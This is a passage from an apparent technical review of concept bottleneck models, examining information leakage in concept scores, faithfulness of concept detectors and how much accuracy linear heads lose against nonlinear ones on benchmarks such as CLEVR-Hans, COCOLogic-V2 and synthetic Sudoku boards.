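| Soft concepts, joint training | 70.8% | 87.6% |
| Hard concepts, joint training | 65.0% | 85.3% |
| Soft concepts, independent training | 63.9% | 85.2% |
| Hard concepts, independent training | 64.4% | 83.6% |
| Autoregressive | 76.1% | 88.4% |

Compared with soft ones, hard concepts lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on birds and 2.3 on animals under joint training, but under independent training they did not lower accuracy on birds and lowered it by 1.6 points on animals. Some of the advantage of soft concepts may therefore come from leakage, which joint training rewards. Some may also come from easier training, since a network cannot learn directly through a rounding step. The autoregressive model did better than all four simpler designs, so modelling the connections between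 concepts may recover some of the lost accuracy without relying on leakage.

Another approach keeps the soft scores but penalises extra information in them. Almudévar and colleagues point out that the usual concept loss requires each score to contain its concept but allows it to contain other information too. Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a loss term for the error in predicting each score from the true concept value. For yes-or-no concepts, this term pulls every score towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Random noise added to the scores during training also blurs small differences between them. In the exclusive-or example, the added term would penalise the model for giving a present concept 0.99 in one case and 0.51 in another.

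Galliamov and colleagues instead penalise the total information that the concept scores carry about the image. They report less leakage and better class predictions. On birds, the accuracy of the independently trained hard model rose from 64.4% to about 69%, and that of the joint soft model from 70.8% to 72.7%. They describe the improvement as consistent, but on the animals both versions of the penalty slightly lowered the accuracy of the independently trained hard model.

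None of these remedies lets a linear head express more rules. If the class depends on an exclusive-or of concepts and leakage was hiding this, removing the leakage exposes the head's errors.

### The argument for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against removing all leakage. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model cannot be accurate if its head receives only the listed concepts. The paper considers leakage *benign* if the scores preserve the information that the concepts lack and each concept's own information stays in a known place where a user can correct it.

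To encourage models to respond to concept corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that measures the class error after replacing every concept with its true value. In one test on the bird photographs, using only 22 of the 112 concepts, an independently trained model classified 47.6% correctly. A model with 500 additional unlabeled units reached 73.3% and also responded well to corrections, but it hardly responded to them when trained without the new term.

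Both models had linear heads, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare their weights. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species belonged to the same concepts in both models. For comparison, two models that differed only in their random starting values shared 4.5. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as strong evidence that the leaky model uses the concepts much as the other model does.

The comparison leaves out the smaller weights, but many small contributions from the leaky model's 500 unlabeled units can outweigh five large ones from concepts. The model's additional 26 points of accuracy must come from information outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial but considers it more useful than an equally partial explanation from a much less accurate model. That is reasonable if users know how much of each class score comes from unlabeled units.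 Users can read this share from a linear head if those units are separate from the concepts, but they can't see how much information has leaked into the concept scores themselves.

The argument also applies only when concepts are missing. If the listed concepts determine the class and only the linear head is inadequate, a different head can solve the task without leakage. Parisini and colleagues note that missing concepts and an inadequate head produce similar symptoms. Training a flexible head on the true concept values can again distinguish them.

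### When two linear steps ignore the concept names

Many label-free models use a linear detector as well as a linear head, and together the two amount to one linear classifier on the image's feature vector. A small example shows how little the concept names may then matter. Suppose the feature vector has two numbers, a and b, and the detector computes two concept scores:

c₁ = a + b and c₂ = a − b

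Any weighted sum pa + qb of the features can be written as a weighted sum of these scores:

pa + qb = ½(p + q)·c₁ + ½(p − q)·c₂

If the features are a vector of d numbers and the concept detector has d independent directions, a linear head can reproduce every linear classifier on the features. This is true whether the concepts are named "beak" and "wing" or given meaningless names. The head cannot reproduce some classifiers if the detector has fewer independent directions, or if the head is sparse and can use only a few concepts for each class.

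The number of directions needed can be well below d. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that if the feature vectors lie in an m-dimensional subspace, m or more random directions are enough to reconstruct each vector exactly, and with it the original network's prediction. If the detector is linear, the head that does this is linear too. If the detector ends in a reversible nonlinear function, the head has to undo that function first.

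*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* tests whether predictions rest on the named concepts by using meaningless ones. One set consists of 2,500 random strings of letters, such as "hboxpfschan", and another of words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law, such as "mancipatio". The detector learned to predict a vision-language model's similarity score between each image and each string or word. With either set, fully linear models correctly classified over 85% of images from 100 ImageNet categories. Replacing sensible concepts with random strings made almost no difference to accuracy.

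Schmalwasser and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-100. As they added random directions, accuracy approached that of the network without concepts. Models with named concepts from common sources were only marginally better than models with the same number of random directions. Good classification is therefore very weak evidence that a model uses the concepts it displays.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a nonlinear detector as the remedy. The detector has two layers with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) between them. The abstract places the nonlinear step between the concepts and the classifier, but the method section places it inside the detector. The head is still a sparse weighted sum of the concept scores, so its weights are as readable as before, but it has the same limits as any other linear head. The detector is harder to inspect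 because a concept no longer corresponds to a single direction in the feature vector.

With the nonlinear detector, replacing the sensible concepts with random strings lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 60%, so the choice of concepts now mattered. But 60% is still far above the 1% expected from guessing among 100 categories, so a model can still rely heavily on scores with meaningless names.

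The algebra also allows predictions that don't depend on the named concepts. The detector is trained to predict similarities to text, each of which is a linear function of the vision-language model's image vector. If it predicted them perfectly, the head would receive many linear functions of that vector and could again combine them into an ordinary linear classifier. The ReLU prevents this collapse for the detector's feature vector, but not necessarily for the vision-language model's image vector.

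In the supplement to *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, the nonlinear detector reduced accuracy from 88.0% to 82.3%. The researchers then trained the head to imitate a linear classifier that uses the image features directly, which raised accuracy to 85.6%. They say the resulting models still need testing for leakage. Leakage is a concern because the classifier they imitate does not use concepts.

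They also propose a way to find unsuitable concepts before training. It measures the entropy of each image's similarity scores, which is lower when the scores concentrate on a few concepts. With one vision-language model, SAIL, the average entropy on ImageNet images was 3.66 for sensible concepts and 4.50 for concepts from Roman law. With CLIP, the averages were 4.479 and 4.480, and on bird images the Roman law concepts had slightly lower entropy than the real bird attributes. The measure therefore seems unreliable for CLIP, which many label-free designs depend on.

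### Detectors that learn the wrong concept

A model without leakage can still mislead if its "striped" score measures something other than stripes. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a detector *faithful* if it predicts the true concepts as well as possible on the task's own images. They treat unfaithfulness as a separate problem from leakage, and either can occur without the other.

Researchers tested whether predictions rest on the named concepts by using computer-drawn objects whose known shapes, colours and textures form 36 classes. They trained detectors with concept labels from several sources. For each detector, they compared a head trained on its scores with a head that follows the correct rule from concepts to classes. The second head works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

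| Source of concept labels | Concepts correct | Classes correct, trained head | Classes correct, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

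The trained heads classified almost perfectly with every detector, because training could fit them to whatever the scores measured. The correct rule's accuracy varied widely between detectors. With labels from Grounding DINO, it was right only 4% of the time, barely better than guessing, although 85% of the concept predictions were correct. Each image has only one shape, colour and texture, so most concepts are absent, and a detector that rarely reports any of them can still be right most of the time. Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs and often failed to find these concepts in simple drawings on a white background. The results might be better on photographs.

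One of the two causes of unfaithful detectors that Schmalwasser and colleagues identify is training on images that look different from those in the task. The network's features for a striped fabric sample and a striped drawn square can differ, even though "striped" may mean the same thing for both. They estimate this risk by training a classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. The more easily it separates them, the worse the concept detector tends to do on the new images, with a correlation above 0.9. The method needs no concept labels for the task.

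The other cause is systematic labeling errors. If a labeling model labels images "boat" whenever they contain water, the detector learns to associate boats with water. Random errors largely cancel out, which explains the good result with 25% random errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore measure the correlation between label errors and the network's features. Grounding DINO had a slightly lower, and therefore better, correlation (0.142) than CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). Yet it did by far the worst with the correct rule, so this correlation alone is a poor guide for choosing a labeling model.

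### How well machine-labeled concepts match expert labels

Debole and colleagues examined the same question with more varied images, comparing machine-made and human labels on the birds, Shapes3d and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with concepts such as hair colour and glasses. The best labeling model on CelebA was LLaVA, which answers questions about images. Its labels had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. No labeling model was best on all three datasets, so a good result on one is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

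They then trained models with linear heads on different concept labels. In the table, the class score is F1, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. The last column measures leakage, also from 0 to 1.

| Images | Source of concept labels | Class score | Concept AUC | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Human or known | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes3d | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
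| Shapes3d | Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Faces | Human or known | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Faces | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Faces | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Birds | Human or known | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Birds | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

On all three datasets, the CLIP-trained model classified about as well as the one trained with expert labels, but its concepts were much less accurate. The concept figures are hard to interpret because guessing normally gives an AUC of 0.5, and values below that mean either that many scores ranked images in the wrong order or that the published values are on a different scale. Either way, the gap in concept accuracy between the models is large.

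To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. They train one linear classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on the predicted scores, then add more concepts and repeat. If the classifier trained on predicted scores does better, those scores must contain information about the class that the true values lack. They average this advantage over all the repetitions to get the final leakage score.

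The low leakage values for birds do not by themselves show that the predictions rest on the named concepts, because the true bird concepts already come close to identifying the species and leaked information had little to add. The CLIP-trained bird model had almost no measured leakage, but its concepts were the least accurate of the three. The measure can also miss information that a linear classifier cannot extract. A low class score tends to reduce measured leakage too, which may have happened with Grounding DINO on Shapes3d.

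## How much accuracy a linear head costs in experiments

Leakage and badly detected concepts can both hide the errors of a linear head, so the accuracy lost by using one is easiest to measure when all the concept values are correct. Few experiments are set up this way, and most compare heads on the scores of a real detector, so the result also depends on how good those scores are.

### Perfect concepts on a toy dataset

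Turan and colleagues generated 5,000 of their toy images, trained a linear layer and a small perceptron on the correct concepts of 80% of them, and tested both on the rest.

| Task | Linear layer | Perceptron | Always guessing the more common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| An orange square or a blue circle, but not both | 76.6% | 95.3% | 55.7% |
| Exactly one blue shape | 67.7% | 98.2% | 59.4% |

The last column is a baseline calculated for this report, as Turan and colleagues do not report one. They also do not state how they sampled the images, so the calculation assumes that each number of shapes, each form and each colour is equally likely. An image with n shapes then has exactly one blue shape with probability n/2ⁿ, which is 1/2, 1/2, 3/8 and 1/4 for one to four shapes. The average is 40.6%, so always answering "no" is right 59.4% of the time.

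Under this assumption, the linear layer beat guessing by only eight points on the counting task, and a better linear head exists. The cutoff "at most one blue shape" is wrong only for the 23.4% of images with no blue shape, so it scores 76.6%. A head with this cutoff would score about 22 points below the perceptron instead of 30. Training is not guaranteed to find it, because training minimises a smooth loss rather than the number of mistakes.

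The linear layer's 76.6% on the other task is harder to interpret, because the paper describes the class as images with "either an orange square or a blue circle", which could include images with both. If images with both count, 76.6% of uniformly drawn images belong to the class, which is exactly the linear layer's score, so the layer may have learned only to answer "yes" every time. The remedy that Turan and colleagues propose suggests that images with both don't count, in which case the layer did 21 points better than guessing.

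A linear head cannot solve either version, because the slots list shape and colour separately. Among four images with one shape each, the orange square and the blue circle are positive, while the blue square and the orange circle are negative. The two pairs have the same midpoint, so no linear boundary can separate them.

### Two heads on the same concept scores

Turan and colleagues also compared a linear and a nonlinear head on five larger datasets. For photographs, both heads received scores from SpLiCE, a method that describes CLIP's image vector with a few entries from a vocabulary of 10,000 common words and two-word phrases. For computer-drawn scenes, both heads received slots from the Neural Concept Binder, which learns to describe objects without concept labels. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

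| Dataset | Linear head | Nonlinear head | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.6% | 69.0% | 0.4 | 1% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 95.4% | 98.1% | 2.7 | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.4% | 79.3% | 3.9 | 16% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 89.1% | 97.8% | 8.7 | 80% |
| COCOLogic | 58.8% | 70.1% | 11.3 | 27% |

A linear head generally loses little accuracy when a class resembles a list of attributes and more when a logical rule defines it. ImageNet is the clearest example of a small loss. Its classes are kinds of things, and the vocabulary often includes a concept nearly identical to the class, so the head needs to combine little other information. For the class "candle", the concepts that the linear head used most often included "candle" and "candles", and for "slot machine" they included "slots" and "slot".

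CIFAR-100 fits the pattern less well. Its classes are also kinds of things, but the nonlinear head gained almost four points. The photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so the scores may be noisy and the nonlinear head may have made better use of them, though the experiment doesn't test this.

The choice of scores can matter as much as the choice of head. Turan and colleagues also trained a perceptron on CLIP's similarity to all 10,000 vocabulary entries, without reducing them to a few. It reached 77.1% on ImageNet, 86.0% on CIFAR-100 and 81.4% on COCOLogic, between 7 and 11 points more than the nonlinear head in the table. However, 10,000 similarities are more than enough to reconstruct CLIP's whole image vector, so this gain is weak evidence about the named concepts.

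### CLEVR-Hans: attributes that belong to the same object

Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, introduced the two CLEVR-Hans datasets of computer-drawn scenes. The dataset's page, *CLEVR-Hans*, lists the class rules. CLEVR-Hans3 has three classes:

- a large cube and a large cylinder
- a small sphere and a small metal cube
- a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere

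CLEVR-Hans7 adds four more:

- a small cyan object in front of two red objects
- at least five small objects, including a green, a brown and a purple one
- three spheres in the left half of the image, in a tenth of cases together with three metal cylinders in the right half
- three metal cylinders in the right half

These rules depend on which attributes belong to the same object. Suppose two scenes each contain a metal cube, a small rubber sphere and two rubber cylinders. In the first scene, the cube and one cylinder are large and the other cylinder is small, so the scene belongs to the class "large cube and large cylinder". In the second, the cube is small and both cylinders are large, so the scene belongs to the class "small sphere and small metal cube". Both scenes have two large objects, two small ones and the same shapes and materials. If the colours match too, the pooled counts are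 identical, and a linear head over slots with separate entries for these properties cannot classify both scenes correctly for every order of the slots.

The linear head still classified 95.4% of CLEVR-Hans3 correctly, probably because such pairs are uncommon. Scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder tend to have more large objects and more cylinders than other scenes, and a weighted sum can use both counts. CLEVR-Hans7 is harder because "in front of" requires comparing the positions of two objects, and "three spheres in the left half" requires combining each object's shape and position.

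The nonlinear head for these scenes was a Set Transformer, a network that compares the slots with one another and gives the same output whatever their order. Its 97.8% accuracy on CLEVR-Hans7 shows that the slots contain nearly all the necessary information, so most of the linear head's errors come from the head itself. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of nonlinearity, because the Set Transformer ignores slot order by design, while the linear head had to learn a separate weight for every entry of every slot.

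CLEVR-Hans also has built-in shortcuts. In the original training scenes, the large cube in the first class is always grey, while in the test scenes it can be any colour. Turan and colleagues removed these shortcuts for the comparison above, then restored them to see how they affected each head. The table gives accuracy on test scenes without shortcuts.

| Training data | Hans3, linear | Hans3, nonlinear | Hans7, linear | Hans7, nonlinear |
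|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes with shortcuts | 90.5% | 95.0% | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| 20% of scenes without shortcuts | 93.5% | 98.1% | 87.2% | 97.0% |

The nonlinear head was more accurate than the linear head on test scenes without shortcuts in both CLEVR-Hans3 and CLEVR-Hans7. When every CLEVR-Hans7 training scene had shortcuts, the nonlinear head lost more accuracy between validation scenes with shortcuts and test scenes without them (7.4 points, against 5.1 for the linear head), as one might expect if a more flexible head exploits shortcuts more. On CLEVR-Hans3, however, it lost less. Cleaner data raised the nonlinear head's accuracy on CLEVR-Hans7 by 6.3 points but the linear head's by only 1.9, which is what one would expect if the linear head is limited mainly by its form.

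### COCOLogic: rules about which objects are present

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* introduced COCOLogic, a set of about 24,500 photographs of everyday scenes from the MSCOCO collection. Each photograph belongs to one of ten classes, including these:

| Class | Rule | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied Interior | A couch or chair, and a person | 8,252 |
| Empty Seat | A couch or chair, and no person | 4,954 |
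| Leash vs Licence | A dog or a car, but not both | 4,188 |
| Odd Ride Out | Exactly one of bicycle, motorcycle, car and bus | 3,570 |
| Pair of Pets | Exactly two of cat, dog and bird | 56 |
| Animal Meets Traffic | A horse, cow or sheep, and a car, bus or traffic light | 24 |

All ten rules depend only on which kinds of object are present, not on how many there are or where they are. A flexible head given correct image-level concepts could therefore classify every image correctly.

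A linear head could not, even with a separate output for each class. Consider four photographs that contain none of the other objects named in the rules:

| Objects in the image | Class |
|---|---|
| Dog | Leash vs Licence |
| Car and bicycle | Leash vs Licence |
| Bicycle | Odd Ride Out |
| Dog and car | Odd Ride Out |

Each pair contains one dog, one car and one bicycle in total, so the two pairs have the same midpoint and no linear head can classify all four images correctly. Some errors are therefore unavoidable if the data include such images, but not necessarily many.

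There may be few, because the researchers discarded every image that did not satisfy exactly one rule. Any image with a couch or chair satisfies either "Occupied Interior" or "Empty Seat", depending on whether it also shows a person, so every such image left in the dataset belongs to one of these two classes. The concepts "couch", "chair" and "person" are therefore enough to recognise both classes, which make up 54% of all images. A linear head with correct concepts could easily do this, so if the linear head's 58.8% is ordinary accuracy, many of its errors must come from poor concept scores. Accuracy rose to 68.8% when *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* kept the linear head but added concepts for individual objects, which supports this explanation.

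The 11-point difference between the two heads on COCOLogic is also uncertain, because the two scores may use different measures of accuracy. Turan and colleagues report 58.84% ± 0.09 for the linear head. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks*, an earlier paper, reports the same figure as test accuracy, so they probably reused it. Their appendix describes their own method's COCOLogic score as balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, and the 70.1% they report for their nonlinear head may be a balanced score too. The five rarest classes contain only 2% of the images but would determine half of a balanced score.

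### Images that almost satisfy the rule

A newer version of the dataset, *COCOLogic-V2*, provides a fairer comparison. Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues (2026) identify shortcuts and uneven class sizes as weaknesses of the original. In their version, a model answers ten separate yes-or-no questions about each photograph, so an image can satisfy several rules. They also add rules about numbers of objects, such as "more cars than trucks, and at least one of each".

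The researchers mainly changed the negative examples. For each rule, they included *near-boundary* images, which fail the rule because of one detail. If the rule is "exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza", an image with only a cup is near the boundary, and so is one with all three. A street scene with none of the three is far from the boundary.

Steinmann and colleagues trained linear heads and perceptrons on five sources of concepts, using 25,000 images. They report balanced accuracy for all images and ordinary accuracy for those near the boundary.

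| Source of concepts | All images, linear | All images, perceptron | Near-boundary, linear | Near-boundary, perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True object labels | 94.0% | 99.6% | 44.1% | 94.3% |
| Mask R-CNN, a pretrained object detector | 88.8% | 92.1% | 42.0% | 48.5% |
| Network trained on the concept labels | 86.0% | 86.7% | 30.8% | 32.9% |
| CLIP concepts for image and objects | 85.8% | 86.2% | 31.2% | 31.3% |
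| CLIP concepts for the whole image | 84.7% | 86.5% | 28.1% | 27.1% |

With perfect concepts, the linear head trailed the perceptron by fewer than six points overall but by 50 points on near-boundary images. The overall score greatly understates the problem because images far from the boundary are easy. For example, a head that learns "at least two of bottle, cup and pizza" misclassifies only the images with all three.

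Steinmann and colleagues describe near-boundary scores below 50% as no better than random guessing. That comparison needs some care because all these images are negative, so a head that labelled every image negative would score 100%. The linear head scored 44.1%, which means it labelled more than half of them positive. It also correctly accepted 96.0% of the images that satisfy the rules. A stricter cutoff would have raised the near-boundary score but caused the head to reject more of the images that satisfy the rules.

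The two heads perform almost equally when the concepts come from real detectors. With CLIP's image-level concepts, the perceptron was 1.8 points more accurate than the linear head overall but slightly less accurate near the boundary. A flexible head cannot apply "exactly two" if its inputs don't reliably indicate which objects are present. The concepts in the original COCOLogic experiment also came from CLIP, so the nonlinear head may have gained its 11 points there without learning the logical rules.

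Comparing a linear head with a nonlinear one on predicted concepts can make the linear head look harmless when poor concept detection limits the accuracy of both, as with Koh and colleagues' knee X-rays.

A flexible head also needs enough examples. Steinmann and colleagues made a small version of the dataset with 24 training images per rule. With true object labels, the linear head scored 58.0% and the perceptron 62.8%, where guessing gives 50%. The perceptron can express these rules but could not learn them from so few images.

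### Failures of the head and failures of the concepts

The rules of COCOLogic-V2 let us separate two reasons for failure. In the table below, *presence flags* record only whether an object is in the image. The last column assumes that the head receives correct flags and counts.

| Rule | Do presence flags determine the answer? | Can a linear head use flags and counts? |
|---|---|---|
| A couch or chair, and no person | yes | yes |
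| A dog or a car, but not both | yes | no |
| Exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza | yes | no |
| At least two cows, two elephants or two sheep, and no person | no | yes |
| More cars than trucks, and at least one of each | no | yes |
| Exactly three bowls or exactly three cups | no | no |
| As many people as surfboards, and at least one of each | no | no |

Every head fails in rows with a "no" in the middle column because image-level flags lack the necessary information. If only the last column has a "no", the concepts are sufficient and the failure comes from the linear head.

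The rule about cars and trucks shows why it can help to include both flags and counts. With counts alone, a linear head fails. Two cars with no truck and two cars with two trucks are both negative, but their midpoint is two cars with one truck, which is positive. A flag for "truck present" solves the problem. The head can use the score

cars − trucks + M · (truck present) − M − 0.5

where M is larger than the number of cars in any image. Without a truck, the score is always negative. With one, M cancels out and the score is positive exactly when there are more cars than trucks.

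A linear head can express four of the ten rules if we count this way and read "one of" in the rule "a traffic light and one of bicycle, bus and train" as "at least one". The other six require an exclusive-or, an exact number or equal numbers. Steinmann and colleagues likewise report that the linear head fails on rules that involve exclusive-or or exact counting. The perceptron's near-perfect score on true object labels also suggests that these labels include counts, because no head could follow all ten rules without counts.

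### Benchmarks where a linear head should succeed

An experiment can also rule out the linear head's limits as a cause of error by using a rule that the head can express. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built two such synthetic benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters*. Both use known rules, because existing datasets make it hard to tell whether a model or its data caused a failure. Of the 123 papers on concept bottleneck models that they surveyed, 72 used the bird photographs, whose concept labels are noisy and incomplete.

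One benchmark consists of drawings of fictional robots called Glorps and Drents. Each robot's type depends on a weighted sum of its features. A closed mouth, round body, round head, antennae and triangular ears each add 6 points, pointed feet add 8, knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2. A robot with more than 16.5 points is probably a Glorp. The labels contain a little random noise, so a model given every feature would be right 99% of the time.

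A concept bottleneck model with seven of these features as concepts classified 84.5% of the robots correctly, and 92.0% after a program corrected its uncertain concepts. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88%. The list of concepts deliberately omits elbows. A calculation from the published rule puts the limit at about 93% for any head without information about elbows, so the corrected model was close to that limit.

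In a more realistic version, the concepts covered only the six types of feet that appeared in the training data, while the test data contained ten. Even after all corrections, the model was right about only 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet, compared with 92% of the others. Skirzyński and colleagues also tested three more complex designs that pass extra image information to the head, but none outperformed the ordinary network when the concepts were incomplete.

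Another robot experiment shows how leakage can be mistaken for a problem with the head. A label-free model trained on CLIP's labels classified 71.9% of the robots correctly, but replacing its uncertain concepts with true values lowered accuracy to 53.6%. The true rule is a weighted sum, so a linear head can represent it. Rounding the model's own scores to 0 or 1 lowered accuracy by a similar amount. The model had relied on information in the exact scores, which any correction removes.

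The task in the other benchmark is to decide whether a Sudoku board is valid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and a concept is true if its nine cells contain every digit once. The board is valid only if all 27 are true, which is a logical "and" that a linear head can express.

The models could leave difficult boards to a person, but had to classify the rest with 99% accuracy. On clear images, the standard concept bottleneck model classified 80% of the boards, while the ordinary network classified only 3%. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that the concepts helped by splitting the task into checking each constraint and combining the results.

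A rule with 27 conditions is sensitive to detection errors. When the researchers lowered the image resolution, each detector became only a few percentage points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. The standard model then classified only 59% of the boards.

Perfect concepts did not remove all the uncertainty either. In three of the four designs, including the standard one, between 38% and 49% of the boards left to a person remained undecided after the program had verified every concept. The heads were unsure about invalid boards that broke only a few constraints. These boards are difficult for a linear head because they score close to valid ones. For example, swapping two digits in the same column and block breaks only two rows, so if all the weights are equal, the board's score is only twice that weight below a valid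 board's. The head can give the valid board a 99% probability of being valid and the other board 1% only if each weight is at least 4.6. With smaller weights, it can put both boards on the correct side of the cutoff and still be too uncertain to classify them without help.

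## Adding concepts so that a linear head suffices

A linear head suffices for the Sudoku task only because each of the 27 concepts is whether a particular row, column or block is valid, and a board is valid when all 27 are true. A linear head would fail if the concepts were the digits themselves, such as "the top left cell is a 5". Changing every 1 in a valid board to a 2, every 2 to a 3, and so on, with 9 becoming 1, gives another valid board. Repeating this step produces nine valid boards, and across them each cell holds each digit once. The same is true of nine invalid boards, one filled entirely with ones, one with twos, and so on. The two sets have the same average concept values, so any linear head gives them the same average score and cannot separate all valid boards from invalid ones.

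Turan and colleagues call concepts *linear-sufficient* if a linear head can use them to solve the task, and point out that every task has such concepts. To find images with exactly one blue shape, a designer can add the concept "exactly one blue object", give it a weight of 1 and ignore the others. For images with an orange square or a blue circle but not both, two new concepts are enough: "orange square and no blue circle" and "blue circle and no orange square". They are never true together, so the head can add them and subtract 0.5.

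In the counting example, the new concept is the same as the class, so the detector computes the whole classification and the head's weights explain none of it. An added concept is more useful when it determines only part of the classification and a person can check it, as with a Sudoku row.

### Objections to extra concepts

Turan and colleagues object that concepts that make a linear head sufficient are often much harder to detect, that they become less readable as they become more specific, and that each task needs its own set.

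An exact count can be harder to detect than the presence of an object. If a detector finds each of three bowls 90% of the time, independently, it finds all three only 73% of the time but at least one 99.9% of the time. Combinations of many properties may also be hard to learn. In *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023), a neural network learned to reproduce products of yes-or-no terms. It usually learned short products directly, but it first represented long ones as mixtures of shorter ones and only later removed the mistaken parts. The experiment was simple, and a detector with labels for each part of a combination might do better.

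Some new concepts need no new detection. If the model already has scores for "orange square" and "blue circle", a program can compute "orange square and no blue circle" from them, though errors in those scores carry over to the result. The objection is stronger when the existing concepts lack the necessary information, for example when they record that a blue shape is present but not how many there are. Adding the name "red cube" to a model that relies on CLIP is also risky, since CLIP often fails to link a colour to the right object.

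The readability objection is weaker for short combinations, because "exactly one blue object" is about as easy to understand as "blue object present". But if the detector scores "orange square" and "orange square and no blue circle" separately, correcting the first leaves the second unchanged, and the two may then contradict each other. Computing the second from the first avoids this.

Experts have often already named the combinations of concepts they need. Joint space narrowing, one of the knee concepts, describes the gap between two bones rather than the appearance of either one. Bird attributes such as wing colour already link a colour to a body part. The medical term "respiratory symptoms" is a single concept for "cough or breathlessness", which is half of what a linear head needs for the rule that requires one symptom from each of two groups. The objection that each task needs new concepts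 applies mainly to tasks without such a vocabulary. For example, "exactly one blue object" is of little use for the task with the orange square and the blue circle.

Simply adding more concepts has mixed results. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model*, had GPT-5 generate five concepts for each of two tasks, labeled the images with CLIP, and then added five more concepts for the linear head. They compared the linear head with one that learns interactions between concepts. The table shows AUC.

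| Task | Linear, 5 concepts | Linear, 10 concepts | Interactions, 5 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in celebrity portraits | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.936 |
| Cat or dog | 0.711 | 0.869 | 0.878 |

Park and colleagues conclude that interactions matter more than the number of concepts. The portrait results fit that conclusion, but for cats and dogs, adding concepts closed almost the whole gap. The added concepts were ordinary properties such as "long tail", which nobody had designed to make a linear head sufficient. The nonlinear head can also capture nonlinear effects of a single concept, so interactions may not explain all of its advantage.

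### Products of concepts

Instead of inventing concepts for each task, a designer can add products of the existing ones. If a and b are hard concepts, ab is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so it is the concept "a and b". The exclusive-or is then

a + b − 2ab

which is 1 when exactly one of the two is present and 0 otherwise. The head is still a weighted sum, but it now has three inputs. The formula also works for probabilities. If the two concepts are independent given the image, it gives the probability that exactly one is present.

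"Exactly one of n" also needs only pairs. When m concepts are present, m(m − 1)/2 of the pairwise products are 1. The sum of the concepts minus twice the sum of these products is therefore

m − m(m − 1) = 2m − m²

For m from 0 to 4, this gives 0, 1, 0, −3 and −8, so only m = 1 exceeds a cutoff of 0.5. In the toy images, the head would weight the four "blue" entries by 1 and their six pairwise products by −2.

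Parity needs larger products. For three concepts, it is

a + b + c − 2(ab + ac + bc) + 4abc

and for n concepts, it needs the product of all n, as Minsky and Papert's result on its order implies.

Any rule on hard concepts can be written as a weighted sum of products of concepts. Each row of zeros and ones that belongs to the class contributes one term, the product of the concepts that are present and (1 − concept) for each one that is absent. This term is 1 for that row and 0 for every other. Adding the terms and expanding the brackets leaves only single concepts, products of concepts and possibly a constant. For the exclusive-or of a and b, a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) becomes a + b − 2ab.

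The difficulty is the number of products, which doubles with each added concept if all sizes are allowed. Even pairs are numerous:

| Concepts | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 112 (the bird concepts of Koh and colleagues) | 6,216 | 227,920 |
| 10,000 (the SpLiCE vocabulary) | 49,995,000 | about 167 billion |

Each class needs its own weight for each concept pair, so 200 bird species and 6,216 pairs require over 1.2 million weights. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) reports that additive models commonly stop at pairs so that they stay computable and readable. *Escaping Local Views* (2026), which uses concepts to explain the actions of cooperating agents, also stops at pairs. It notes that larger combinations are harder to estimate from limited data, but does not rule out that they matter.

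In *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022) tested products of concepts on bird photographs with 278 concepts, which form 38,503 pairs. Adding all pairs to a linear head raised accuracy from 74.5% to 76.2%. A second version, which builds the pair weights from a smaller set of numbers shared by all species, reached 77.9%, compared with 76.8% for an ordinary neural network on the same concepts. Adding triples did not help. On a larger collection with 1,486 bird species, the linear head reached 39.3%, all pairs 42.9% and the second version 46.1%.

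The pairs may have produced these gains by helping the head handle uncertain concept scores, so the gains don't prove that the species follow rules that a linear head cannot express.

With products, a user also can no longer predict the effect of correcting a concept by looking at one weight. In a + b − 2ab, adding the first concept raises the score by 1 if the second is absent and lowers it by 1 if the second is present. Dubey and colleagues found that about 6% of the pairs were enough for competitive accuracy, but that is still some 2,300 pairs.

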